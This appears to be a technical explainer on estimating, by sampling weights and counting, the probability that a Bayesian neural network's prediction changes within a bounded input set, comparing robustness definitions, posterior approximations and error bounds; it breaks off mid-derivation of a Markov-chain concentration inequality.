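# Estimating the probability that a Bayesian neural network changes its prediction within a bounded input set

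## Bayesian networks, adversarial inputs and estimating a probability by sampling

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of a single fixed value for each. Drawing one set of weights from that distribution gives an ordinary network, and two such draws may classify the same image differently. An ordinary network can also change its prediction when an image is altered too slightly for a person to notice. Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, defined the probability that a randomly drawn network classifies some input close to a test point differently from the test point itself. They also showed how to estimate this probability with a stated margin of error.

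### Softmax, prior and posterior

A classifier with C classes ends in C scores, f₁ to f_C, which can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

σ_h = exp(f_h) / (exp(f₁) + … + exp(f_C))

Softmax converts scores of 2, 1 and 0 into probabilities of roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the network predicts the first class. A prediction can be uncertain even when its softmax value is high. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, give the example of an input far from all the training data. A single network assigns it a class with probability 1, although predictions would vary widely across a distribution over networks.

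The Bayesian approach keeps many candidate sets of weights and gives each a degree of plausibility. It starts from a prior P(w), a distribution over the weight vector w that the modeller chooses before looking at the data; a common choice is an independent Gaussian (bell curve) centred on zero for every weight. The likelihood P(D | w) is the probability that the network with weights w assigns to the labels in the training data D. Bayes' rule combines the two into the posterior, the distribution over weights once the data are taken into account:

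P(w | D) = P(D | w) P(w) / P(D)

Standard training already uses part of this formula. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) explains that minimising the usual classification loss plus a penalty on large weights amounts to looking for the w at which the posterior is highest. A Bayesian network instead uses the whole posterior. To classify an input, it averages the softmax outputs of all networks, weighted by the posterior, and picks the class with the highest average, called the averaged prediction.

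Nobody can compute this posterior exactly for a network of useful size. The numerator is easy to compute for any given w by running the network over the training data. The denominator, P(D), is the integral of the numerator over every possible w. This integral has no closed formula because the network's layers are non-linear, and there are too many weights to calculate it by brute force. One of the networks that Cardelli and colleagues tested, a small classifier for two kinds of traffic sign, has about 4.3 million weights. A grid with just ten values per weight would have 10 to the power of 4.3 million points. In practice, the networks are nearly always drawn from an approximation, q, so any estimate describes q rather than the exact posterior.

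### Four ways of drawing the weights

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) samples from the posterior by simulating physical motion. In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) compare it to a particle sliding over the graph of the density. From the current weights, the algorithm picks a random momentum, follows the resulting motion in many small steps, and then accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that corrects for the errors of the stepwise simulation. It needs only the numerator of Bayes' rule and its gradient, so P(D) need not be known. Neal (2012), in *MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics*, recalls that the first statistical use of the method was on neural networks. HMC assumes nothing about the shape of the posterior, and its draws follow the exact posterior if it runs long enough. However, it can require a great deal of computation.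 Izmailov and colleagues needed up to tens of thousands of passes over the training data for a single draw, and spread the work over 512 specialised chips. Sampling has since become much faster. According to Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, newer samplers take about as long as ordinary training once they have a good starting point, and have handled image classifiers with 11 to 73 million weights. Sommer and Rügamer also argue that the accept-or-reject correction is not worthwhile at that size, but without it the draws are no longer guaranteed to follow the exact posterior, however long the sampler runs.

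Variational inference replaces the posterior with the closest member of a simpler family of distributions. In the version of Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, every weight has its own Gaussian, independent of the others, with a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, so that training adjusts two numbers per weight instead of one. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. Minimising the divergence from q to the posterior is the same as minimising

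KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log P(D | w)]

where E_q is the average over weights drawn from q. P(D) has dropped out, so ordinary gradient methods can do the work. A draw is then almost free: take standard Gaussian noise for each weight, multiply by σ and add μ. The draws are also independent of one another, which those of HMC are not. What suffers is the shape, because a single hump with independent weights cannot reproduce a posterior with many separate peaks. The low cost makes the method useful as a first stage, and Thiagarajan, Zaki and Shields (2025), in *Accelerating Hamiltonian Monte Carlo for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, use a variational fit to speed up HMC on networks with tens to hundreds of thousands of parameters.

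Monte Carlo dropout builds on dropout, a common training method that switches off randomly chosen units of the network at each training step. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training this way is a form of variational inference, although strictly the posterior it approximates is that of a related model, the deep Gaussian process. A sample from the distribution q is the set of trained weight matrices with randomly chosen columns set to zero, so drawing a network means choosing at random which units to switch off. Dropout normally makes a new choice for every input. Testing whether a single drawn network changes its prediction requires keeping the same units off for all the inputs, because otherwise the comparison is between different networks.

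The Laplace approximation can be applied to any network that has already been trained. It places a Gaussian on the trained weights, with a spread set by the curvature of the loss, so the Gaussian is narrow in directions where the loss rises steeply and wide where it is flat. The covariance matrix is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives. For the 4.3-million-weight network above, that matrix would have about 18 trillion entries, so users keep only its diagonal or some blocks, or treat only the last layer as random. Daxberger and colleagues warn that averaging networks drawn from such a Gaussian can predict poorly under common approximations of the curvature. The usual remedy is to predict with a linearised version of the network, which is awkward here because the drawn networks would no longer make the predictions.

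### Adversarial inputs and the set around a test point

Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), after finding that they could change a network's prediction almost at will by altering an image imperceptibly. In the standard illustration, which Daniely and Mehalel also use in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), a network classifies a picture of a panda correctly but misclassifies it after someone adds a small, carefully computed pattern that is invisible to the eye.

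*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes the effect to many small input changes adding up. Suppose a unit computes a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight shifts the sum by εmn. This shift grows with n even though no input moves by more than ε, and an image has thousands of inputs. Random noise of the same size shifts the sum far less because its effects mostly cancel out. Thousands of random samples around a test point can therefore miss an adversarial input close to it.

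To make "close" precise, one fixes a bounded input set T around the test point x*. Madry and colleagues did this in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), where a set of allowed changes defines what the adversary can do. Two choices of T are common:

- In the maximum norm, T holds every input in which no single coordinate differs from x* by more than ε. Geometrically this is a box.
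- In the Euclidean norm, T holds every input whose straight-line distance from x*, the square root of the sum of the squared differences, is at most ε. This is a round ball.

Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, examined a photograph of a 50 km/h sign with a maximum-norm radius of 2/255. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and the classifier receives these values rescaled to the range from 0 to 1. A radius of 2/255 lets every value move up or down by up to two levels, so a red value of 120 can become anything from 118 to 122, a change nobody would see. The images in that experiment have 2,352 colour values. With five options for each, the box holds about 10 to the power of 1,644 distinct images, which is too many to test one by one.

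The two norms allow different changes to an image. The corners of this box are at a Euclidean distance of about 0.38 from the centre, so a Euclidean ball of that radius contains the whole box. The ball also contains images in which one colour value changes by 97 levels while the rest stay the same.

Researchers who test ordinary networks mostly use a few standard radii. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists 8/255 in the maximum norm and 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 in the maximum norm for ImageNet, which has a thousand classes. Even networks trained to resist attack remain vulnerable at these distances. The most resistant CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's survey at 8/255 correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.28% under attack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper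 and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.7% on unaltered images and 62.3% under attack for a strong ImageNet classifier at 4/255.

Putting a distribution on the weights does not remove a network's vulnerability to adversarial inputs. In *Attacking Bayes*, Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024) successfully attacked Bayesian networks with fairly simple methods, including networks whose weights were sampled with HMC, and found errors in the earlier studies that had reported built-in resistance. Daniely and Mehalel consider untrained convolutional networks with independent Gaussian weights. They prove that, under mild conditions, at least 95% of these networks change their answer after one computed step from the input. For a typical input x with d coordinates, the length of that step is of the order of ‖x‖/√d. Independent Gaussians are also the usual prior, so for such networks the probability of a change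 is close to 1 before training. One has to measure how much training lowers this probability for each network and test point.

### From drawn networks to coin tosses

The method of Cardelli and colleagues relies on the network being deterministic once its weights are drawn, which keeps the procedure short.

1. Draw a set of weights from the posterior, or from its approximation q. The result is an ordinary network with fixed weights.
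2. Determine whether T contains any input to which this network gives a different prediction from the one at x*.
3. Record 1 if it does and 0 if it does not.
4. Repeat with fresh draws, n in all, and divide the number of ones by n.

Each record is a toss of a biased coin that comes up 1 with probability p, the change probability, because p is defined as the probability that a drawn network has a changing input in T. The proportion of ones is an estimate of p. Its accuracy can be calculated from p and the number of tosses, without using the size of the network or the shape of the posterior. Any inference method that can supply draws will work.

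The difficulty is now all in the second step, which needs a verifier, a program that tries to prove that a fixed network's prediction is constant over all of T. Only the weights are sampled, so the proof has to cover every input in T. Cardelli and colleagues contrast this with methods that sample inputs from a probability distribution. Those methods can give a tiny probability of failure when adversarial inputs exist but fill a negligible part of the space, which is a problem in safety-critical settings, where it matters whether any exist at all.

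The idea of counting comes from statistical model checking, a technique for analysing random systems such as communication protocols or failing hardware. Younes and Simmons, and separately Hérault and colleagues, proposed it for systems with too many possible states to examine exhaustively. The technique simulates many random runs of the system, records whether the event of interest occurred in each, and computes a confidence interval from the count (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024, *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*). Cardelli and colleagues replaced each simulated run with a sampled network and used a sampling scheme that Jegourel, Sun and Dong had published for model checking in 2018.

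Suppose someone draws 20 networks and, for 3 of them, finds an input that changes the prediction. The estimate of p is then 3/20, or 0.15. This estimate alone gives no guarantee about p, since quite different values of p could have produced it. If p were 0.05, there would still be three or more such networks in about 8% of experiments. If p were 0.30, there would be three or fewer in about 11%. Even if p were exactly 0.15, there would be exactly three in only about one experiment in four.

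A confidence interval shows how precisely the count determines p. Its coverage is the probability that the procedure produces an interval containing the true value. Budde and colleagues recommend the Clopper–Pearson interval, which has at least its stated coverage for every p. For 3 changes in 20 draws, the 95% interval runs from about 0.03 to 0.38. The coverage guarantee requires that the draws are independent, the check is always right, and the number of draws was fixed beforehand. Many popular formulas have lower coverage than stated. Budde and colleagues found that a number of model-checking tools return wrong intervals more often than they should, frequently because they use a normal approximation that fails when p is close to 0 or 1, and p is close to 0 for a network that resists most changes.

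## Choosing which probability to estimate

Counting can estimate the probability of any event that is either true or false of a drawn network, so one has to choose the event before drawing networks. Cardelli and colleagues defined two such events, one about how far the softmax output moves and one about the predicted class. Other papers use different quantities with very similar names. For the same networks and test point, one of these quantities can be 1 while another is 0.

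### A shift in the output or a change of class

Let f^w be the network with weights w, and σ(f^w(x)) its softmax output for the input x. In what Cardelli and colleagues call Problem 1, the event is that some input in T moves the softmax output by more than a chosen threshold δ:

p₁ = P( there is an x in T with |σ(f^w(x*)) − σ(f^w(x))| > δ )

The probability is over weights w drawn from the posterior. The bars stand for a distance between two lists of class probabilities, such as the largest difference in any one class, and the user may choose a distance that ignores some classes. The Bayesian network is "robust with probability at least 1 − η" if p₁ is at most η. T only has to be bounded, so it need not contain x* and can be a list of altered images that an attack has produced.

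The result depends heavily on the threshold δ, which has no natural value. With two classes and δ = 0.2, a network counts as changed if its probability for the predicted class falls from 0.95 to 0.70, even though it still predicts the same class. A fall from 0.55 to 0.45 switches the prediction to the other class but does not count.

Problem 2 concerns the class itself:

p₂ = P( there is an x in T with m(x*) ≠ m(x) )

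Here m(x) is a random class, not the most probable one. The chance that m(x*) equals class h is the softmax probability of h, averaged over the posterior. If the average is 0.7 for class A and 0.3 for class B, then m(x*) is B three times in ten. This definition includes data uncertainty, which is noise in the labels, as when people would read a smudged digit differently. p₁ reflects only model uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the right weights.

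The formula for p₂ does not specify how the random classes at different inputs are related. Softmax gives every class some probability, so if the class at each x in T were drawn independently, an infinite T would almost surely contain an input whose class differs from m(x*), and p₂ would be 1 for every network. The algorithm of Cardelli and colleagues avoids this by drawing only one class, the reference class m(x*), from the averaged softmax probabilities. It draws the weights w separately, finds the input in T where the drawn network gives the reference class its lowest probability, and tests whether the class changes there.

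This procedure rates an uncertain test point as unsafe however small T is. Suppose every drawn network gives A a probability of 0.55 and B a probability of 0.45 throughout T. Every network then predicts A everywhere in T, so the prediction never changes. But the reference class is B in 45% of the draws, and in those draws the prediction differs from it at every input in T, including x*. So p₂ is 0.45 even if T contains only x*. With ten classes of nearly equal probability, it would be about 0.9. Even when the prediction is fairly confident, with two classes and an average probability of 0.9 for A, p₂ cannot fall below 0.1 for any T that contains x*.

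One can defend this, since an input that the model cannot classify is hardly a safe one. But a high p₂ is then no evidence that adversarial inputs exist. The change probability p avoids the problem by comparing each drawn network with itself. If c_w(x) is the class to which the network with weights w gives the highest score, then

p = P( there is an x in T with c_w(x) ≠ c_w(x*) )

In an extra experiment on handwritten ones and sevens, Cardelli and colleagues found that Problem 2 behaves roughly like Problem 1 with δ set to the shift that causes a misclassification. But that shift varies between networks. A network whose output starts at 0.95 has to shift by 0.45 to change its class, while one that starts at 0.55 has to shift by only 0.05, so no single δ reproduces p exactly.

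### A set of safe outputs

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, replaced the two events with a general requirement on the output. The user specifies a set S of acceptable outputs, and the safety probability is

P_safe(T, S) = P( f^w(x) lies in S for every x in T )

Linear inequalities on the network's final scores define S. With three classes, for example, class 1 keeps the highest score if f₁ − f₂ ≥ 0 and f₁ − f₃ ≥ 0. These inequalities can use the raw scores because softmax does not change their order.

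The same form covers networks that predict a number instead of a class. In the paper's opening example, a Bayesian network learns the curve y = x³ from noisy points, T is the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and S is the interval from −5 to 5. P_safe is then the probability that a randomly drawn curve stays between −5 and 5 throughout T. S can also be defined to require low confidence. In their 2023 work, Wicker and colleagues showed pictures of clothing to a digit classifier and counted its averaged output as safe if no class had a probability above 0.4.

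The definition of safety probability uses the same set S for all networks, so it applies one reference class to all of them. The safety probability would equal 1 − p if S were instead chosen separately for each network, to contain exactly the outputs that keep that network's own class at x*.

### The reference label

That common class can be the true label of x* or the averaged prediction there. For ordinary networks, *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) sorts the definitions in use by what the answer at the altered input has to differ from:

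- the network's own answer at the original input ("prediction change");
- the true label of the original input ("corrupted instance");
- the true label of the altered input ("error region").

All three probabilities agree if the network classifies the original image correctly and no alteration within T changes the image's true class. In a Bayesian neural network, they can disagree even when the averaged prediction for a test point is correct, because some of the sampled networks may misclassify it.

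Suppose that, of 100 equally likely networks, 80 classify x* as A and 20 as B. Of the 80, 8 switch to B somewhere in T, and of the 20, 4 switch to A somewhere in T. The averaged softmax output at x* is 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B.

| Reference class | Networks that count as changed | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Each network's own class at x* | 8 + 4 | 0.12 |
| A, the averaged prediction | 8 + 20 | 0.28 |
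| B | 80 + 4 | 0.84 |
| Random, as in Problem 2 | 28 with probability 0.75, otherwise 84 | 0.42 |

Using the true label as the reference gives 0.28 if that label is A and 0.84 if it is B. Whenever T contains x*, the probability for a fixed reference class equals p plus the share of networks that assign all of T to a single other class, so it is never less than p. Those additional networks disagree with the reference but are not sensitive to changes in the input within T.

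The network's own class is the right reference for measuring sensitivity alone, and it requires no labels. But it ignores accuracy, so p would be 0 if every drawn network gave every image the same class. With the true label as the reference, the result combines errors and sensitivity. Wicker and colleagues used the true label in 2023 for a collision-avoidance system that advises an aircraft to turn weakly or strongly to either side, or not at all. They divided the possible encounters into 1.8 million boxes and computed bounds on the safety probability in each. The probability was above 0.98 in 74% of the boxes and below 0.05 in about 20%, while the bounds for the remaining 6% were inconclusive. The system's accuracy was 92%, and they subtract 74 from 92 to infer that roughly 18% of its decisions were correct but not robust. This figure includes the undecided boxes. A more cautious reading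 is that errors account for at most 8 of the 20 percentage points of unsafe boxes, which leaves at least 12% that are correct but demonstrably unsafe.

In a 2020 test on handwritten digits, Wicker and colleagues instead used the averaged prediction at x* as the reference. The result measures how many of the networks agree with the system's own decision throughout T, even if that decision is wrong.

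### Four quantities with similar names

Even after one has chosen the reference, "the probability that the prediction changes" can mean several things:

- The change probability p lets the changing input differ from one drawn network to the next.
- The largest single-input probability, r, fixes the input before the draw. For each x in T, one takes the probability that a drawn network classifies x differently from x*, and r is the highest of these values.
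- The averaged prediction either changes somewhere in T or does not. The answer is a yes or a no, because averaging over the posterior leaves nothing random. Wicker and colleagues use the term "decision robustness" when the averaged prediction meets the requirement on all of T.
- The random-input probability belongs to one fixed network. It is the probability that an input drawn at random from T changes that network's prediction.

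A network that keeps its class on all of T also keeps it at any x in T, so r cannot exceed p. Wicker and colleagues prove the equivalent result that, for every x in T, the safety probability is at most the probability that f^w(x) lies in S. Two small examples with classes A and B show how much the quantities can differ.

The first case, scattered flips, has three equally likely networks. Each gives A a probability of 0.9 at x* and nearly everywhere else in T. Each also has its own small region, a millionth of the volume of T, where its probability for A drops to as little as 0.4 and it predicts B. These regions do not overlap. Every network has an input where its prediction changes, so p = 1. At any one input, however, at most one of the three networks has changed, so r = 1/3. A majority vote never flips, because at least two networks predict A at every input. The averaged prediction does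 not flip either, because the average probability for A never falls below (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3, or about 0.73. With a thousand such networks, r would be 1/1000 and p would still be 1.

The second example is a shared drift. At x*, 60% of the networks give A a probability of 0.9 and the other 40% give it 0.4. At another input in T these values have become 0.55 and 0.05. The larger group still predicts A and the smaller group still predicts B, and no network changes its class anywhere else in T, so p = 0. But the average for A falls from

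0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70

to

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.35

and the averaged prediction changes from A to B.

| Quantity | Scattered flips | Shared drift |
|---|---|---|
| Change probability p | 1 | 0 |
| Largest single-input probability r | 1/3 | 0 |
| Averaged prediction changes in T | no | yes |
| Random-input probability of each network | at most one in a million | 0 |

A high p does not imply that the averaged prediction changes, and a p of 0 does not rule out a change. This is because the averaged prediction depends on how confident the networks are, whereas p depends only on which class each network scores highest.

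### What counting can establish about an average

The averaged prediction depends on the whole distribution of networks, so checking a single drawn network doesn't show whether the averaged prediction changes. Events that involve the size of the output as well as the class can still provide a guarantee for the averaged prediction.

One route uses Problem 1, with distance measured as the largest difference in any class. At least a share 1 − p₁ of the networks move by no more than δ anywhere in T, and the rest can move by at most 1. At any x in T, the average for a class therefore differs from its value at x* by at most

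(1 − p₁) δ + p₁

Suppose the average for A is 0.70 at x*, δ is 0.1 and p₁ is 0.05. The average can then fall by at most 0.145, to 0.555, so the averaged prediction remains A on all of T. In the shared drift example, every network moves by 0.35, so p₁ is 1 for any δ below 0.35, and the bound does not rule out a change in the averaged prediction.

The safety probability P_safe can also give a lower bound on the average output. Wicker and colleagues take S to be the set in which the output for one class exceeds a value a, and use Markov's inequality to show that the average output for that class is at least a × P_safe everywhere in T. The inequality requires non-negative outputs, so it applies to softmax probabilities but not to raw scores in general. If 90% of the networks give A a probability above 0.6 throughout T, the average for A is at least 0.54, so no other class can have a higher average.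 If they only give it a probability above 0.5, the guaranteed average is 0.45, which does not rule out a higher average for another class even though 90% of the networks predict A on all of T.

For a system that takes a majority vote, p alone can be enough to show that the vote stays the same throughout T. If 80% of the networks predict A at x* and p is 0.12, at least 68% still predict A at every input in T. In all these cases, the conclusion must allow for error in the sampled estimate. If the bounds are too loose, one can bound the averaged output directly or search for an input that changes it.

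### Random inputs to a fixed network

In *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018), Webb, Rainforth and colleagues keep the network fixed and draw the input from a chosen distribution, for example uniformly from the ball around the test point. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) writes their measure for classifiers as the average, over random inputs X, of an indicator that is 1 when the network's class at X differs from its class at the original input. This is again the probability of a yes-or-no event, but the randomness now comes from the input.

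Averaging this measure over the drawn networks gives at most r, which is at most p. In the scattered flips the three values are at most one in a million, one third and 1. Simple sampling can miss such rare inputs even in small problems. Webb and colleagues tested 500 properties of a six-input network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Of these properties, 172 could be violated, but for 8 of them, ten billion random inputs per property produced no violation.

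Their own estimator found a violation for all 172. It starts with 10,000 random inputs and keeps the 10% that come closest to a violation. It then refills the set with copies of these, moves the copies at random while keeping them at least as close to a violation as the cutoff, and repeats. Each full round multiplies the estimate by about one tenth, so the method reaches a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ in about ten rounds. If the estimate falls below a preset minimum, the method stops and returns 0, which does not prove that no violation exists.

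The argument for using random inputs is that a worst-case standard may be impossible to meet. Webb and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies objects in the path of a self-driving car. It will almost certainly have some adversarial inputs, and knowing only that it is "not robust" does not help the manufacturer decide whether to use it. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue similarly that real-world inputs do not come from an adversary. The same objection applies to p, which can be 1 even for a set of networks that hardly ever fail on random inputs. The choice depends on whether someone is looking for the failures, and Webb and colleagues accept that their measure may be unsuitable against an effective adversary.

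The terminology hides this difference, since Mangal and colleagues use "probabilistic robustness" for random inputs and Wicker and colleagues use it for random weights. Recent work on "probabilistic verification" mostly concerns random inputs. *BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) checks whether a fixed network meets a requirement with probability at least η when its input is random. The experiments add Gaussian noise to correctly classified inputs and mostly set η to 0.95, so a network can pass even if 5% of noisy inputs violate the requirement. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) divides the input space into boxes and uses a verifier to identify those that are entirely safe or entirely unsafe. The probabilities of these boxes are added up to give a guaranteed range for the "safe probability" of a fixed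 network. The paper mentions the verification of Bayesian networks as a separate line of research. Because both methods analyze a fixed network, neither result can be used as a bound on p.

### Matching the quantity to the system

For a system that draws one network per decision, the right probability to estimate depends on what an adversary knows. If the adversary can see the drawn weights before choosing an input, the probability of success is p. Estimating p is also the cautious choice when the system keeps one drawn network for a long time, since the adversary could learn its behaviour. An adversary who knows the posterior but must choose an input before the draw can succeed with probability at most r. In the scattered flips example, the first adversary always succeeds and the second succeeds one time in three.

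According to *When Has a Bayesian Neural Network Sampled Enough?* (2026), Bayesian neural networks usually average the outputs of a fixed number of drawn networks, the same number for every input. For such a system, the relevant question is whether the averaged prediction changes. In this case p measures only how sensitive the individual networks are, which can be useful for comparing posteriors but is not the probability that the system fails.

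An average of k networks only approximates the average over the whole posterior. If the system always uses the same k networks, their average is one fixed function, which a verifier can in principle check without any sampling. If it draws k new networks for each decision, the probability that their average changes its prediction can again be estimated by counting. Each trial draws k networks, averages their outputs, and records 1 if this average changes its prediction anywhere in T and 0 otherwise. For k = 1, the probability of recording 1 is p. As k grows, this probability approaches 1 if the prediction of the full posterior average changes in T and 0 if it does not, apart from exact ties. Each check is harder for larger k because the verifier has to handle k networks at once.

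## Drawing networks from the posterior, and what the guarantee assumes about it

Every error bound on the count assumes that the draws are independent and come from the distribution the claim is about. Variational inference, dropout and the Laplace approximation put the second assumption in doubt because they sample from q, which may be far from the exact posterior. HMC draws are not independent, because each one starts from the previous one.

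### From q to the exact posterior

The fraction of networks drawn from q that change their prediction somewhere in T estimates p_q, the change probability under q. The change probability under the exact posterior, p_post, can differ from p_q. To bound the difference, let A be the set of all weight vectors whose network changes its prediction somewhere in T. This set depends on x* and T but not on the distribution of the weights, so p_q and p_post are the probabilities of the same set under q and the posterior.

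The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. Since A is one such set,

|p_q − p_post| ≤ d_TV(q, posterior)

An estimate within θ of p_q is therefore within θ + d_TV of p_post. If θ = 0.075 and d_TV = 0.2, the estimate is within 0.275 of p_post. The argument requires the set A to be the same under q and the posterior. If the reference class is the averaged prediction, that class may differ between q and the posterior, and the inequality no longer applies.

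Pinsker's inequality bounds the distance by the KL divergence:

d_TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

Variational inference minimises this divergence, but because P(D) is unknown, a user can't tell how small it has become.

The divergence would also have to be extremely small. To guarantee a distance of at most 0.075, Pinsker's inequality needs a divergence of at most 0.011. When the weights are independent under both distributions, the divergence is a sum over weights, so a network with 4.3 million weights is limited to an average of about 2.6 billionths per weight. If both distributions are Gaussian with equal means, that allows an error of about 0.005% in each standard deviation. An error of 1% in each would raise the bound to about 15, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. The true distance would also be almost exactly 1, because the sum of the squared, rescaled deviations from the means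 would differ between the two distributions by about 29 of its standard deviations. We could therefore tell from a single draw which distribution it came from.

p_q and p_post can be equal even when the distance between q and the posterior is close to 1. Swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the weight vector but not the function. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) describes this symmetry and several others. A layer of 512 units has 512! orderings, and under the usual Gaussian prior the posterior contains an identical copy of every region for each ordering. If q matched one copy perfectly and put no probability on the others, its distance from the posterior would be practically 1, yet p_q would equal p_post. The bound is valid but too coarse, and the difference between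 p_q and p_post can only be measured with draws from the posterior itself.

Dropout is an extreme case because it gives all its probability to a finite list of weight vectors, one for each choice of units to switch off. An exact posterior with a density gives that list a probability of 0, so the total variation distance between the two is exactly 1. *Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) shows that this mismatch also leaves the KL divergence undefined, so Pinsker's inequality does not apply. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports that the dropout distribution also fails to narrow as the training set grows.

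### How far the approximations lie from long HMC runs

The main evidence still comes from the HMC runs of Izmailov and colleagues, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) treats as the reference posterior. For CIFAR-10, they ran three chains and kept 240 draws from each. They then compared the averaged predictions of methods that need less computation with those of HMC, on both the normal test images and corrupted versions. In the table, "same class" is the share of images for which the method and HMC predict the same class. "Distance" is the total variation distance between their class probabilities, averaged over images.

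| Method | Same class, normal | Distance, normal | Same class, corrupted | Distance, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One HMC chain against the other two | 94.0% | 0.074 | 86.0% | 0.133 |
| Best stochastic-gradient sampler | 92.7% | 0.099 | 80.9% | 0.194 |
| Ensemble of 50 separately trained networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 79.3% | 0.220 |
| Variational inference | 88.8% | 0.136 | 75.5% | 0.245 |

The stochastic-gradient samplers use a small batch of training data at each step and skip the accept-or-reject correction. Variational inference did worst of the Bayesian methods, and all methods matched HMC less closely on the corrupted images. Adversarial inputs also differ from the training data, so close agreement with HMC on normal images is weak evidence about p.

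None of these distances can replace d_TV in the bound on p. Averaging the class probabilities never increases the distance between two distributions, so apart from sampling noise, these distances are lower limits on the distance between the weight distributions. Two sets of networks can have the same average class probabilities but very different change probabilities.

Newer comparisons mostly measure how well each method predicts. Kobialka and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with 76,106 weights. Accuracy was 78.5% with a Laplace approximation, 71.3% with variational inference and 82.7% with a stochastic-gradient sampler run in ten chains. The geometric mean of the probability given to the correct class was about 0.19, 0.43 and 0.60 respectively. These results favour sampling, but a method can predict well without being close to the posterior, and this sampler also only approximates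 it.

Theory explains part of the gap. Feng and colleagues point out that variational inference is guaranteed to reach the exact posterior only if its objective is convex and the posterior belongs to the chosen family of distributions. A Laplace approximation captures only one peak of the posterior (*Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights*, 2025), while dropout produces several peaks that the true posterior does not have (*Uncertainty Quantification with the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*, 2025).

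Missing some of the posterior's peaks matters if they lead to different predictions. Fisher and Marzouk (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?*, tested this on small regression networks. They restricted the inner weights to 200,000 randomly chosen candidates, which let them calculate the distribution of predictions exactly. In many settings, different candidates fitted the training data about equally well but predicted clearly different values for a new input. An approximation built around one candidate would understate the spread of predictions. Its estimate of p could be too high or too low, because the networks near one peak may all keep their predictions across the input set while those near another all change them. This might be why Cardelli and colleagues saw their dropout estimates jump almost directly from 1 to 0.

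HMC has the same problem, because the draws of a finite run also come from some q. Izmailov and colleagues acknowledge that HMC could miss a region holding most of the posterior probability even when the diagnostics look good. Sommer and Rügamer, who argue for sampling, concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large Bayesian neural networks with a realistic amount of computation.

### Correlated draws

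An HMC draw resembles the one before it unless the simulated particle has travelled far enough. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a path length of π/2 times the standard deviation of the prior. For a prior with standard deviation 1 and steps of 0.01, that is about 157 steps per draw. Cardelli and colleagues used that standard deviation and step size for their fully connected networks, but took only 5 steps per draw. They then applied a bound that assumes independent draws, without discussing correlation, so their stated error bound is unproven for the HMC results. Their variational and dropout results do not have this problem.

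To see what correlation costs, let Z₁, Z₂, … be the yes-or-no outcomes of successive checks and ρ_k the correlation between outcomes k draws apart. The integrated autocorrelation time is

τ = 1 + 2(ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …)

For a long run, the variance of the proportion of ones is about τ times what it would be with independent draws. So n correlated draws give about the same precision as n/τ independent ones, and n/τ is called the effective sample size. If the correlation between two draws is multiplied by a constant a for each further step between them, then τ = (1 + a)/(1 − a), so a = 9/11 (about 0.82) gives τ = 10.

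A standard bound requires 292 independent draws to keep the error within 0.075 with failure probability 0.075. With τ = 10, 292 draws are equivalent to only about 29 independent ones. The error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent draws, so it widens by a factor of √10, from 0.075 to about 0.24. An estimate of 0.15 would then be compatible with any p from 0 to 0.39.

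This calculation is a heuristic because the effective sample size describes the variance of the estimate, while the guarantee concerns the probability of a large error. The user must also estimate τ from the same draws. If all 292 outcomes are 0, the user cannot calculate the correlations, and the run might come from a very robust posterior or from a chain that has not yet left a robust region.

### What a rigorous bound requires

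Concentration inequalities for Markov chains, the class of random processes to which HMC belongs, can replace the heuristic. The version in Kachaiev (2026), *A short operator proof of Hoeffding inequalities for Markov chains*, applied to yes-or-no outcomes in both directions, gives

P(|estimate − p| ≥ θ) ≤ 2 exp( −2nθ² (1 − λ)/(1 + λ) )

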